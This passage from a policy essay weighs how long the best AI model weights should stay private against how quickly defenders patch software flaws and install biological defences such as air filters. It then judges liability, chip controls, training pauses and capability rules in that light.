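The damage is unclear. In *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, Alspach (2026) noted on the day of the release that the researchers who had seen attacks had not established how many organisations were affected or who the attackers were.

The ten weeks of repair work would fit within a four-month lag, so withholding the best models could have given PHP's developers enough time if no weaker model could find the flaws. But once developers publish a repair, a weaker model may be enough to attack anyone who has not installed it, as the Firefox test with GLM-5.3 showed. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

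Evidence from the rest of 2026 also suggests that defenders find flaws faster than they protect everyone from them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen comparably. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC expected attacks to rise, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company that lets an AI change its live systems risks an outage, which matters little to a criminal attacking somebody else.

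By November the agency had seen the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though Martin adds that they exploited no new kinds of weakness. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said Linux developers had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. The number of repairs has become a burden, because a small hospital can't check a thousand updates a month by hand.

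After the Zero Energy result, the agency told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises its advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Both are possible with existing technology. Organisations that update automatically have a good chance of keeping pace with open models, while those that take months to update probably don't, however long the best weights stay private.

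### Why biological defence is slower

Most of the biological defences Buterin mentions are equipment that somebody has to manufacture and install in millions of buildings. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little six months would achieve. Suppose each person infected with a new virus infects three others, always indoors, and that air filters prevent 80% of infections in the buildings that have them. If filtered buildings account for a share *c* of indoor contact, each person infects this many others:

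*R* = 3 × (1 − 0.8*c*)

The outbreak shrinks only if *R* is below 1, which requires *c*, the share of buildings with filters, to be above 83%. If a country fitted filters to 10% of its buildings each year, it would need more than eight years to reach that level. After six months, *c* would be 5% and *R* would be 2.88, which would hardly slow the outbreak. If AI made installation ten times as fast, the country would need about ten months.

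Buterin's argument relies on something like that last case. It is reasonable if AI can transform the economy within a few years, because the same AI could install filters. But an open model might become able to help someone make a dangerous virus before AI can speed up construction, and people would then install the filters at the ordinary pace. His argument is therefore stronger for the risk from a distant superintelligence than for the risk from a criminal in 2027.

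Some biological defences could spread more quickly. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, though a determined attacker could look for a supplier that does not check. Governments can also stockpile masks. These measures would help even if no filters were fitted. Several months would be enough to extend them, but not to replace the slower measures.

### What follows for the alternatives

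If defences keep pace with attacks, liability becomes more useful. Companies could pay for the losses from most attacks, and courts could concentrate on businesses that failed to install security updates or to provide them for products they sold. If defences fall behind, the losses could exceed any company's assets, and careful businesses would suffer along with careless ones. Compensation would then depend on insurers or governments.

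Chip controls can lengthen the lag, because a developer in China that struggles to get chips will probably take longer to match the best closed models. That gives defenders more time to repair software. If they use the time well, governments may be able to avoid the most intrusive controls, such as inspecting what people run on their own chips. Otherwise, a longer lag only delays the attacks, and the controls still could not stop someone who needs just one copy on one server.

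A pause is harder to judge because it could also hinder computer security defenders. Buterin's soft pause would shut down the data centres that run the best closed models, while criminals could keep using open models on older or exempt machines. That could leave defenders worse off than no pause. A limit on training alone, like the Compute Pause Button, would let defenders keep their current models and continue repairing software, with no stronger open model arriving in the meantime.

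If biological defences are years behind, a pause on training is much more valuable, but one or two years may be too short. A country that installs air filters in 10% of its buildings a year would have reached only 20% after a two-year pause. The pause would need to last longer, or governments would need to install equipment much faster than they normally do. Neither would help if somebody had already published a model capable of serious harm.

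Capability rules can treat the two dangers differently. For hacking, a regulator could let a developer publish a model's weights some months after vetted defenders got access to the model, provided they had repaired the flaws it found. The threshold could also rise as ordinary computers became harder to attack. The October leak suggests basing the delay on how many organisations have installed the repairs, since many remain exposed after repairs become available.

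For biology, the same rule could keep the weights private for many years, until enough defences were in place. Scott Alexander's plan to wait for a first attack before imposing restrictions would also be dangerous, because the necessary equipment would take governments years to install and would not be ready for a second attack.
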